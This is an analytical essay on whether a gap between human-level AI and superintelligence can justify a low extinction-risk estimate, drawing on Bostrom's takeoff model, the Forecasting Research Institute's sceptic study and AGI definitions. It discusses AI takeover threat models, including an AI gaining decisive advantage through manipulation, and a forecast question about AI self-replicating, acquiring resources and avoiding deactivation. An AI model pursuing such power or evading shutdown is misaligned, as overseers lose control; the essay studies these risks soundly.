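# Can a gap between human-level AI and superintelligence justify a low estimate of extinction risk?

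## What does the argument claim?

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though authors draw the threshold in different places. Since the 1950s, some writers have argued that such AI would soon lead to machines far more capable than any person, and that those machines could take control of the world or destroy humanity. Writers usually call such an outcome an existential catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can include a future where people survive but permanently lose control of events.

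Some researchers and forecasters think human-level AI likely this century and extinction from it very unlikely. These beliefs pull against each other if human-level AI turns quickly into something much stronger. One way to hold both is to deny that it will:

1. Human-level AI will probably arrive this century.
2. AI could cause human extinction only if some AI system had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.
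3. No AI system will gain such an advantage within the period considered.
4. So the risk of extinction from AI within that period is low.

Premises 2 and 3 support the conclusion. The premise that human-level AI will arrive does not, but it is listed because it seems to threaten a low estimate. Anyone who doubted it could argue for a low estimate more directly. Because of the phrase "within the period considered", how long the gap must last depends on the period the estimate covers. An estimate of the risk up to 2100 requires a gap that lasts until 2100, and an estimate for humanity's whole future requires one that never closes.

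The four steps above depend on what AI will be able to do. They don't assume that AI systems will have harmless goals, that developers will succeed at alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals people intend), or that governments will act effectively in time, though people also reach low estimates on those grounds.

### From human-level AI to world domination

The worry that the argument addresses predates the field's current methods. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists Alan Turing as an early source. In 1951, Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The British statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every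 intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Yet Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern vocabulary. In a 1997 definition reproduced on the discussion site LessWrong, he described superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost every area, and he counted wisdom and social skills among those areas as well as creativity in science. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, predicted that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take much less time than getting to human-level AI. Writers now call that step the takeoff. In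 the fastest case he described, a machine improves itself repeatedly, faster each time, and the takeoff lasts weeks or hours. He also allowed for a gradual takeoff with many competing systems.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the book, defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The standard is relative. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, an AI system that could dominate the world of 2026 might fail in a later world full of systems nearly as good. The speed of takeoff also matters so much to Bostrom for this reason, because a faster takeoff puts the leading project further ahead of a rival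 that started a few months behind.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, breaks Bostrom's reasoning into numbered propositions in order to attack it. The argument begins with a research project that builds a machine able to modify itself. The machine improves its own intelligence because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Machines are easier to improve than brains, so the improvements come quickly and build on one another, causing an intelligence explosion. The explosion gives the machine a decisive strategic advantage and the power to decide humanity's fate. The machine's goals probably do not match human values, so humanity is in great danger. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey, notes that this last step assumes intelligence does not bring benevolence, whereas a Kantian tradition in ethics holds that more rational beings understand morality better and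 are better at acting on it.

According to the gap argument, this chain could break between a machine about as capable as a person and one that could dominate the world, even if both ends of the chain are right. The intelligence explosion may never happen, or a highly intelligent machine may fail to turn its intelligence into power.

Bostrom has a simple model for the explosion:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, t is time, O is "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) and R is "recalcitrance" (how strongly the system resists improvement). Benthall considers two cases. In both, the system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence, and outside researchers add a constant amount, so O = aI + b. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.7 × k/a units of time once the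 system supplies most of the optimization power. If recalcitrance instead rises with intelligence, so that R = cI + d, intelligence eventually grows by a roughly constant amount, a/c, per unit of time. Benthall thinks rising recalcitrance is plausible because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for each new one.

That result does not put a ceiling on intelligence, because a machine that gains a fixed amount each year eventually passes any given level. Neither Bostrom nor Benthall offers a unit of intelligence, so we can't use the equation to work out whether that would take five years or five hundred. The model has a ceiling only if recalcitrance becomes infinite at some finite level of intelligence.

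Benthall finds limits of that kind in prediction, a skill that many others depend on. He considers a Bayesian agent, which starts with probabilities for various hypotheses and revises them as data come in. Such an agent could calculate its revisions more accurately until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the full speed of its hardware. It cannot improve its starting probabilities by thought alone. Better data would help, but it has to interact with the world to get them. Benthall concludes that improvement through software runs out and that further progress depends on hardware and data, whose cost the system does not control. He says that this is not a decisive refutation. His analysis does not place perfect calculation or full hardware speed near the human level, and a company can keep raising the hardware limit by buying more chips.

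### A ceiling, a slow takeoff or a physical bottleneck

In the ceiling version of the argument, AI ability levels off at the human level or a little above it, however much anyone spends. Yampolskiy (2017) describes the dispute behind this version in *The Singularity May Be Near*. The philosopher David Chalmers argues by induction that if every AI system can build a slightly more capable successor, enough generations lead to superintelligence. His proof assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. The computer scientist Toby Walsh replies that a system could improve itself an infinite number of times and still gain only a bounded amount overall. If the first improvement adds 10% of the original ability, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20%. Walsh's mathematics is sound, but it shows only that a ceiling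 is possible. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) goes a little further, expressing doubt that there is enough room above human intelligence for exponential growth, or for more than a small number of steps, but it doesn't estimate where the ceiling might be.

A ceiling on AI capability would make the gap permanent. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues for a ceiling below what Chalmers calls AI++, a system that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If anyone built one such mind, the paper argues, many would follow and would come to account for most conscious experience, so a typical observer would be one of them. Since humans are not, it concludes that such minds will probably never exist. Few people will change their forecasts because of this argument,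 but the paper also notes a consequence of any argument for a ceiling. Progress that stops before AI++ could also stop before the human level, so belief in a ceiling should lower one's probability of human-level AI. The paper allows that this probability might still exceed 50%, but anyone who wants it much higher needs a reason to think the ceiling lies just above the human level.

The slow version of the argument sets no ceiling on AI capability. AI still reaches superintelligence, but this takes many years, and in the meantime institutions adapt and rival developers catch up. Benthall's steady growth fits this version. The word "slow" can mislead about how many years the gap lasts. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a critical survey of reasons for doubting AI risk, observe that a soft takeoff might last only ten or twenty years. They also report the view of the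 AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that "slow" refers to how gradual the change is rather than to how long it lasts. A gradual takeoff from 2040 to 2060 does not support a claim about the whole century unless the gradualness itself prevents any one system from pulling ahead.

In the physical version of the argument, AI may become very intelligent, perhaps even quickly, without becoming correspondingly powerful. A drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond. A machine can design a chip factory in an afternoon, but people then need years to build it. Physical bottlenecks like these, which more intelligence barely shortens, lie between intelligence and power rather than between human-level AI and superintelligence. The world could therefore contain a superintelligent system for years before that system could dominate anything. How reassuring this is depends on how the system would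 gain power. Bostrom's 2009 essay lists advanced molecular manufacturing and new weapons among the things a superintelligence could develop, and both need laboratories and plants. It also lists persuasion and manipulation, which need much less physical infrastructure.

Only a ceiling on AI capability removes the risk permanently. A slow takeoff only delays it, as does a physical bottleneck, since trials end and factories get built. A low estimate based on either one holds for a stated period and is little guide to the decades after it. The ceiling would also have to limit the speed of thought as well as its quality. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne repeat Bostrom's observation that one can imagine a being that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster.

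### The risk as a sum

The numbered premises sound like certainties, and nobody is certain of them. Written with probabilities, the argument looks like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × [P(advantage | AGI) × P(catastrophe | advantage) + P(no advantage | AGI) × P(catastrophe | no advantage)]

P is probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". "AGI" means human-level AI arrives within the period, and "advantage" means some AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage in that time. The sum in the bracket covers two kinds of future with human-level AI, those where a system gains this advantage and those where none does.

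Both parts of the sum have to be small for the estimate of extinction risk to be low. The gap keeps the advantage part small by making P(advantage | AGI) small. It doesn't reduce the other part, and even gives it more weight, because a less likely advantage makes futures without one more likely. The argument therefore needs Premise 2, which states that those futures are safe from extinction.

In an example with invented figures, human-level AI has a probability of 80%, an AI system gains an advantage in 5% of those cases, and half of such advantages end in catastrophe. If catastrophe without an advantage has a probability of 1%, the total risk is about 2.8%. If that probability is 5% instead, the total is 5.8%, most of it from futures in which no AI system gains an advantage. Certainty that no system will gain an advantage would then reduce the risk only to 4%. If futures without an advantage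 carry no risk at all, the chance of an advantage must still be below 2.5% for the total to be below 1%.

Cappelen and colleagues make a similar calculation over a few thousand years. Their "plateau" covers both scientific barriers and a worldwide ban on research. They calculate that someone who gives a plateau an 80% chance must still give humanity a 75% chance of surviving in the remaining cases, through alignment or human oversight, to keep the risk of destruction under 5%. Their calculation has no term for futures without an advantage because they call AI "extremely powerful" only when it has the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. A plateau below that level is therefore safe by definition.

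A defender of the gap argument faces the same choice of definition. The broad definition makes premise 2 trivially true but premise 3 much harder to defend, since premise 3 must then rule out every AI system that could destroy humanity by any means. Bostrom's narrower definition, world domination, makes premise 3 easier to defend but premise 2 harder, because domination may be much more difficult than destruction, according to the EA Forum entry. The estimate also depends on what counts as a "catastrophe". Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not mere political control by AI. A defender who counts only extinction will get a lower estimate from the same beliefs about the future.

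Several authors think the futures without an advantage are dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues describe a world without superintelligence in which millions of human-level systems control weapons and large parts of the economy, and compete strategically with people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the overt takeover of the traditional story with an "accumulative" path, on which smaller harms from AI weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, hold that AI could become a source of existential risk before it reaches human level. The formula leaves out that last possibility because it multiplies everything by P(AGI).

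## Who expects human-level AI but almost no extinction risk, and how long a gap do they need?

Some people do hold both of the beliefs that the gap argument tries to reconcile. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for specialists in threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term progress in AI. They also had incentives to persuade one another, but neither group changed its views much.

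FRI then ran a smaller study to find the source of the disagreement. It used an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to identify where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. The full report came out in March 2024, and *Risk Analysis* later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

### The sceptics and the concerned

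For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics worked with 11 people who were concerned about AI. FRI chose the sceptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

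Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the disagreement. The forecasts barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI.

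These are the median answers on the questions that matter most for the gap argument:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

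"Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. To settle the question, FRI would poll a standing panel of US economists and require more than 60% of them to agree that AI had passed that threshold. This is a demanding definition of human-level AI, and the sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that it would be met.

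In the study, "existential catastrophe" means either extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, it doesn't include a permanent loss of control. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive.

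The last question in the table asked participants for the year by which they expected the balance of power between AI and people to be at least as lopsided as the one between people and other species in 2023. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that these sceptics think such a shift is less than 50% likely ever to happen. The shift differs from a decisive strategic advantage, since power could pass to many AI systems without any one of them dominating, and some participants did not consider it a bad outcome. The question is still the closest thing in the study to a forecast of when the gap will close, because a single system able to dominate the world would presumably fit the description.

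FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so the study doesn't measure how common the sceptics' position is. With 11 people in a group, one or two different recruits could noticeably shift the median. The sceptics' final forecasts of catastrophe ran from 0.0001% to 2%, with a mean of 0.46%, almost four times the median.

### Why the sceptics expect a long delay

Four centuries is a long gap between AI that exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work and the consequences of that AI. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for an explanation in the participants' written reasoning and in follow-up calls with three of the sceptics.

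Several of the sceptics' reasons concern tasks that powerful AI still couldn't do. They pointed to self-driving cars, which handled most driving situations long before they could handle the rare ones. Similarly, AI might do more than 95% of cognitive work but leave a "long tail" of important tasks to people. Some also doubted that AI would have enough of the right data to match humans in every domain. Two sceptics expected limited gains from training AI on text, and said they would revise their views if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do.

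The sceptics also cited physical obstacles. They pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is often easier for machines than the movement and perception that any child manages. They expected robots to lag behind software, and thought AI would need capable robots to gain control of physical resources. One participant, Ash (all names in the study are aliases), based this on experience of how hard it can be to keep machines running.

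Sceptics also argued that people take time to adopt a technology. Planners underestimate delays, people stay attached to older tools, and anything AI invents must itself be manufactured and deployed. Some thought powerful AI might never spread widely, because it costs too much or because societies decide against it. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that someone develops powerful AI by 2100 but nobody deploys it widely, compared with a median of 4% in the concerned group.

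Most of this fits the slow and physical versions of the gap argument. Hardly any of it implies a ceiling on AI just above the human level. Part of it concerns the period before human-level AI, since a long tail of unfinished tasks and a shortage of training data would keep AI short of full human ability. Because the study sets its threshold for "powerful AI" at 95%, such AI could arrive with those tasks still unfinished, and some of the sceptics' four centuries may be spent on the last 5%.

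The forecasts for 2030 fit this reading. The sceptics' median was higher than the concerned group's on AI coding (70% against 65%) and on AI solving novel mathematical problems (20% against 10%). It was lower on robotics (5% against 20%), on AI that creates and deploys new AI software by itself (2% against 10%), and on whether the computing power needed for leading performance in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a single month (2% against 15%). Participants spent only about ten minutes on each of these questions, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the sceptics expected less from robots and from AI's ability to improve itself, which are two ways the gap could close quickly, though they did not generally expect less from AI.

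Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed on more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals often died out after humans arrived on most continents. The three follow-up calls were unlikely to settle the question of the sceptics' gap between powerful AI and the displacement of humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study lists it as needing more research.

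### A danger for later centuries

The sceptics are far less relaxed about the long run than a figure of 0.12% suggests. FRI also asked both groups about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction through AI, the death of half of humanity, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median forecasts for at least one of these were as follows:

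| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole thousand years, the groups estimate similar chances of a bad outcome, about 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The sceptics put most of that risk after 2100. One sceptic, James, said his view would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century". He thought superintelligence would take time to build, more time to become misaligned, and a long time after that to kill everyone.

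The periods in the table differ greatly in length, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The sceptics' 20% for 2200 to 3023 covers more than eight centuries, or roughly 2.4% per century. Their 12% for the 22nd century is five times that rate. If we take these figures at face value, the sceptics expect the most dangerous time to begin well before 2450, their median date for AI displacing humans.

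But these forecasts cover much more than extinction. For a large drop in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI, the sceptics' median was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%. A sceptic could therefore expect serious trouble from AI in every century and still think extinction very unlikely throughout. The thousand-year forecasts show that the sceptics mostly expect the wider danger to come later. Some, clearly including James, also expect extinction later, while others doubt it will happen.

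### How unlikely must a decisive advantage be?

The following illustration uses the study's medians to show what would have to be true of the gap if it alone justified the sceptics' low estimate. None of the participants reasoned this way, and FRI did not ask them about decisive advantages.

Suppose that catastrophe never happens without a decisive advantage. The sum in the previous section then has only one part left:

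P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(advantage | AGI) × P(catastrophe | advantage)

The sceptics' medians are 0.12% for the left side and 0.9 for P(AGI). Dividing the first by the second gives 0.133%, which must equal the product of the two remaining probabilities. If an advantage leads to catastrophe 30% of the time, the chance that some system gains one by 2100 can be at most 0.44%, or about 1 in 225. If it leads to catastrophe only 5% of the time, that chance can be as high as 2.7%.

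The limit stays low under other assumptions. At 30%, it rises to 1.7% if we use the sceptics' mean of 0.46% instead of their median. It rises to 3.7% if "catastrophe" means the death of more than 60% of humanity, for which the sceptics' median was 1%. By comparison, the concerned group's medians of 20% and 88% imply a 76% chance of an advantage at the same 30%. The gap could therefore in principle explain the whole disagreement between the groups, but only if the sceptics were almost certain that the gap will last beyond the end of the century.

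### How long must the gap last?

To turn these probabilities into years, we need a date for human-level AI and some view of how the length of the gap might vary. Suppose such AI arrives in 2035, which leaves 65 years until 2100. The simplest assumption is that the chance of some system gaining a decisive advantage is the same in every later year, provided none has done so yet. The length of the gap then follows an exponential distribution, and if its median is m years,

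P(advantage by 2100) = 1 − 2^(−65/m)

A median of 30 years means that half the probability falls within the first 30 years, three quarters within 60, and a little more by 2100. The last column below shows how high the chance of catastrophe after an advantage can be while the total risk stays at 0.12%.

| Median gap | Chance of an advantage by 2100 | Highest chance that an advantage ends in catastrophe |
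|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 78% | 0.17% |
| 100 years | 36% | 0.37% |
| 400 years | 11% | 1.3% |
| 1,700 years | 2.6% | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.45% | 30% |

The sceptics' median date of 2450 corresponds to a median gap of roughly 400 years. Even a gap that long leaves about an 11% chance of an advantage before 2100, because half the probability falls before the median date, some of it much earlier. Lowering that chance to 0.44% with an exponential distribution would require a median gap of about 10,000 years.

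The exponential distribution puts more probability on the early years than many sceptics would accept. If the obstacles are building robots, converting industries and changing habits, an advantage in 2036 is much less likely than one in 2236. Suppose a sceptic thinks the gap has a median of 400 years and about a two-thirds chance of being between 200 and 800. With a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the number of years), the chance of a gap shorter than 65 years falls to exactly the 0.44% the argument requires. But if a less certain sceptic keeps the same median and gives the same two-thirds chance to a range from 40 to 4,000 years, the chance of a gap shorter than 65 years rises to just over a fifth.

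A gap of 400 years can therefore support the low estimate, but the forecaster must know its length to within a factor of about two. Many participants in both groups stressed that forecasts this far ahead deserve little trust, which is hard to reconcile with so narrow a range. A sceptic could instead answer that the gap will never close. Someone who thinks this 50% likely can halve the chances in the table, though half of 11% is still more than 5%.

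The gap needed also depends on when human-level AI arrives, and most of a 90% chance by 2100 could fall late in the century. If human-level AI came in 2080, only 20 years would remain, and an exponential gap with a median of 400 years would leave a 3.4% chance of an advantage by 2100. Lowering that chance to 0.44% would require a median of about 3,100 years.

All these calculations combine medians from separate questions, which is not strictly valid. The sceptic with the median answer on powerful AI may not be the one with the median answer on catastrophe, and possibly nobody in the group holds both views. A proper calculation would work out the implied chance from each participant's own answers before summarising across the group. In the study's thousand-year forecasts, the sceptics' medians for bad outcomes in the three periods add up to 39.6%, but their median for avoiding all the bad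 outcomes was 70%, which leaves only 30% for bad outcomes. This mismatch suggests that combining medians could change the results by about a third, perhaps more, but is unlikely to turn 11% into 0.44%.

### What else the sceptics rely on

An exponentially distributed gap of 400 years cuts the chance of an advantage by 2100 about ninefold, from certainty to 11%. The estimate of catastrophe has to fall by another factor of about 80 to reach 0.12%. The sceptics explain this further reduction partly by how hard they think it is to kill everyone, even for an AI that kills many people. They also doubt that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people, and they expect researchers to make progress on alignment and governments to react to early signs of danger. Finally, they stress that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong within a short period.

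The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the sceptics' low estimate. Their median chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%. If the sceptics' main reason were that some people would survive, they should have given a much higher chance of mass death on this scale, and the two groups should have been closer.

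FRI also split extinction by 2100 into three causes. The sceptics' median was 0.02% for AI causing extinction intentionally, 0.01% for AI causing it unintentionally, and 0.03% for humans using AI to cause it. The concerned group's medians, in the same order, were 12%, 3% and 0.5%. The sceptics' largest figure is for human misuse, which need not involve an AI system with an advantage over anybody. If we count only the other two causes, the chance of an advantage at 30% can be no more than about 0.11%, and the gap would have to be even longer.

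A defender of the sceptics may reply that a low estimate can rest on several moderately strong reasons combined. If there is a 10% chance that AI gains an advantage, a 10% chance that its goals are dangerous and a 10% chance that people fail to stop it, the combined chance is 0.1%. This calculation is reasonable if the three factors are independent, but they may not be. If AI gained power much faster than the sceptics expect, developers would have less time to discover bad goals and governments less time to respond, so an early advantage would make the other failures more likely.

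The concerned group distrusted long chains of reasoning less than the sceptics did, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what that means. One thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain step by step why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another replied that if an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough to outweigh the poor record of long arguments about the future. That is a fair reason to be less confident in the concerned group's case, but it applies equally to any detailed account of why AI will surpass people at almost everything and then take centuries to displace them.

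### How often people argue from the gap

Prominent people who play down the risk in public also seldom rely on the gap alone. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. Two models broke each guest's reasoning into premises and conclusions, and a third compared and merged the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

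The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues grouped the chains on each side by the mechanism they rely on. On the question of how quickly AI could gain decisive capability, they count 21 optimistic chains, but only about a third of these depend on a gap above the human level:

- Three deny that current techniques lead to sudden, exponential self-improvement.
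- Two hold that the necessary computing infrastructure takes years to build.
- One holds that each improvement to a complex system creates a bottleneck somewhere else.
- One holds that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI.

The most common mechanism, found in ten chains from ten speakers, is that superintelligence has no credible near-term path, because AI remains narrow and general intelligence may need new breakthroughs. Most of these speakers doubt that human-level AI is close, so they have less need of a gap. The remaining four chains concern points such as the chance to add safeguards at each stage of development and AI's dependence on human infrastructure.

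Arguments about motives and control are more common, with 29 optimistic chains. Six of these rest on the claim that AI has no drive to dominate because it did not evolve, and four on the claim that human oversight and safeguards can manage the risk. The AI researcher Yann LeCun combines several kinds of reason. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with people developing countermeasures along the way. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody gains a lasting decisive advantage. This second expectation supports Premise 3 of the gap argument without assuming any limit on how capable AI becomes.

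One podcast is a poor sample of public opinion, and its host decides who appears. The counts also record how often guests used an argument, which may differ from how much it influenced them. But Koçak and colleagues agree with FRI that optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same account of what AI can do today and differ over what will follow from it. They traced disagreements about existential risk to their roots. Forecasts made up 25.7% of the root disagreements but only 10.7% of the premises, and causal claims made up another 40.1% of the root disagreements. Disputes about present facts were much rarer than the number of factual premises would suggest.

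### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the best evidence of the sceptics' judgement about AI is their record on shorter-term questions, which is not encouraging. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

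These misses do not refute the sceptics' belief in a long gap. A forecaster who expected AI to succeed at a mathematics competition ten years too late can still be right about how long factories and institutions take to change. The experts also erred in the same direction. But faster progress weakens a low estimate for 2100 even if the gap is as long as the sceptics think. For an exponentially distributed gap with a median of 400 years, the chance of an advantage by 2100 is about 5% if human-level AI arrives in 2070 and 11% if it arrives in 2035.

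Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead were more accurate than simple extrapolation on some questions, but much less accurate than they were over short periods. There is almost no evidence about accuracy over 77 years, and even a perfect record over a lifetime would include too few events to test probabilities near one in a thousand.

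FRI therefore looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, some version of this question was expected to reduce their disagreement most. The median sceptic put the probability of a yes at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

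The question requires an evaluator to judge all three abilities together, so neither an incident in which an AI system showed one of them nor a test of replication alone would settle it. James, the sceptic quoted earlier, thought even a yes might mean little, because the models could only just meet the criteria and people would probably respond with stronger safeguards.

Most of the expected agreement comes from the chance that AI doesn't gain these abilities. If years of progress pass without them, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 25% to about 23%. If AI does gain them, the median sceptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1%. Even a total risk of 1% would require a very long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. If an advantage ends in catastrophe 30% of the time and human-level AI arrives in 2035, the gap would need to follow an exponential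 distribution with a median of about 1,200 years.

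## How far apart are human-level AI and superintelligence?

The calculations above count from the arrival of human-level AI, and people disagree about when that is. In his working notes, the researcher Andy Matuschak calls GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because on short intellectual tasks it nearly always did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. Others think AGI is still far off. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. They all saw the same definition of AGI, a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person,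 including tasks outside its original training.

### Where the threshold lies

Some definitions of AGI are much more demanding than others. OpenAI's 2018 charter measures AI against economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sorts systems into five levels by how many skilled adults they outperform. The second level, "Competent", is the closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) tests ten areas of cognition drawn from psychological research on human intelligence. The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and full AGI. FRI, which ran the study of the sceptics, now also surveys a standing panel of experts. The research project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors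 on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey.

The table runs roughly from the weakest definition to the strongest.

| Definition | What a system must do | What it could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learn one Atari game | The ability to hold any job, finish a long project or handle objects |
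| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition | Specialist expertise and physical skill |
| Google DeepMind, "Competent" level | Outperform at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks | The ability of a leading expert in any field |
| Metaculus, full AGI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on academic and programming questions | The independence to replace workers, and the ability to do original research |
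| OpenAI's charter | Work with high autonomy and outperform humans at most economically valuable work | The remaining work, which might include research, management or manual labour |
| FRI's expert panel | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Physical skill, and the ability of the very best professionals |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", without help | A large lead over people, and wide deployment |

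A chatbot with some skill at video games could meet the weak Metaculus criteria. The full criteria also require a robot and much harder examinations, but according to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source on AI forecasts, a system could meet them all and still not act independently enough to replace workers.

If AGI is defined weakly, it is almost trivially true that AGI can exist without superintelligence. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers thought that AGI already existed, and 5.9% thought that superintelligence did. At least 16% therefore believe that AGI exists today but superintelligence doesn't. That belief is reasonable, but it is almost no evidence about how dangerous AI will be in 2060, because AI that only just meets a weak definition of AGI is still far from superintelligence.

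HLMI leaves much less room for a gap before superintelligence. It does every task better than people and at lower cost, including AI research, chip design, persuasion and military planning. Only the size of its lead separates it from superintelligence, which must greatly exceed the best humans, while HLMI only has to exceed human workers. Someone who expects HLMI this century but no superintelligence has to believe that AI will overtake people at everything and then stay just ahead of them for decades.

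### What a 90% forecast means

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will meet the weak Metaculus criteria by 2100. If it does, she gives a 30% chance that HLMI will follow by the same date, so her probability of HLMI by 2100 is 27%. She puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5% and thinks it could happen only after HLMI.

Dividing her 0.5% chance of extinction by her 27% chance of HLMI gives about a 1.9% chance of extinction if machines outperform people at everything. That is still optimistic, but a reader may assume that her "90% to AGI" refers to HLMI, divide by 90% instead, and get only 0.56%. This misreading makes her seem more than three times as optimistic as she is about a world with HLMI, and the reader might look for a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence to justify such a confident view.

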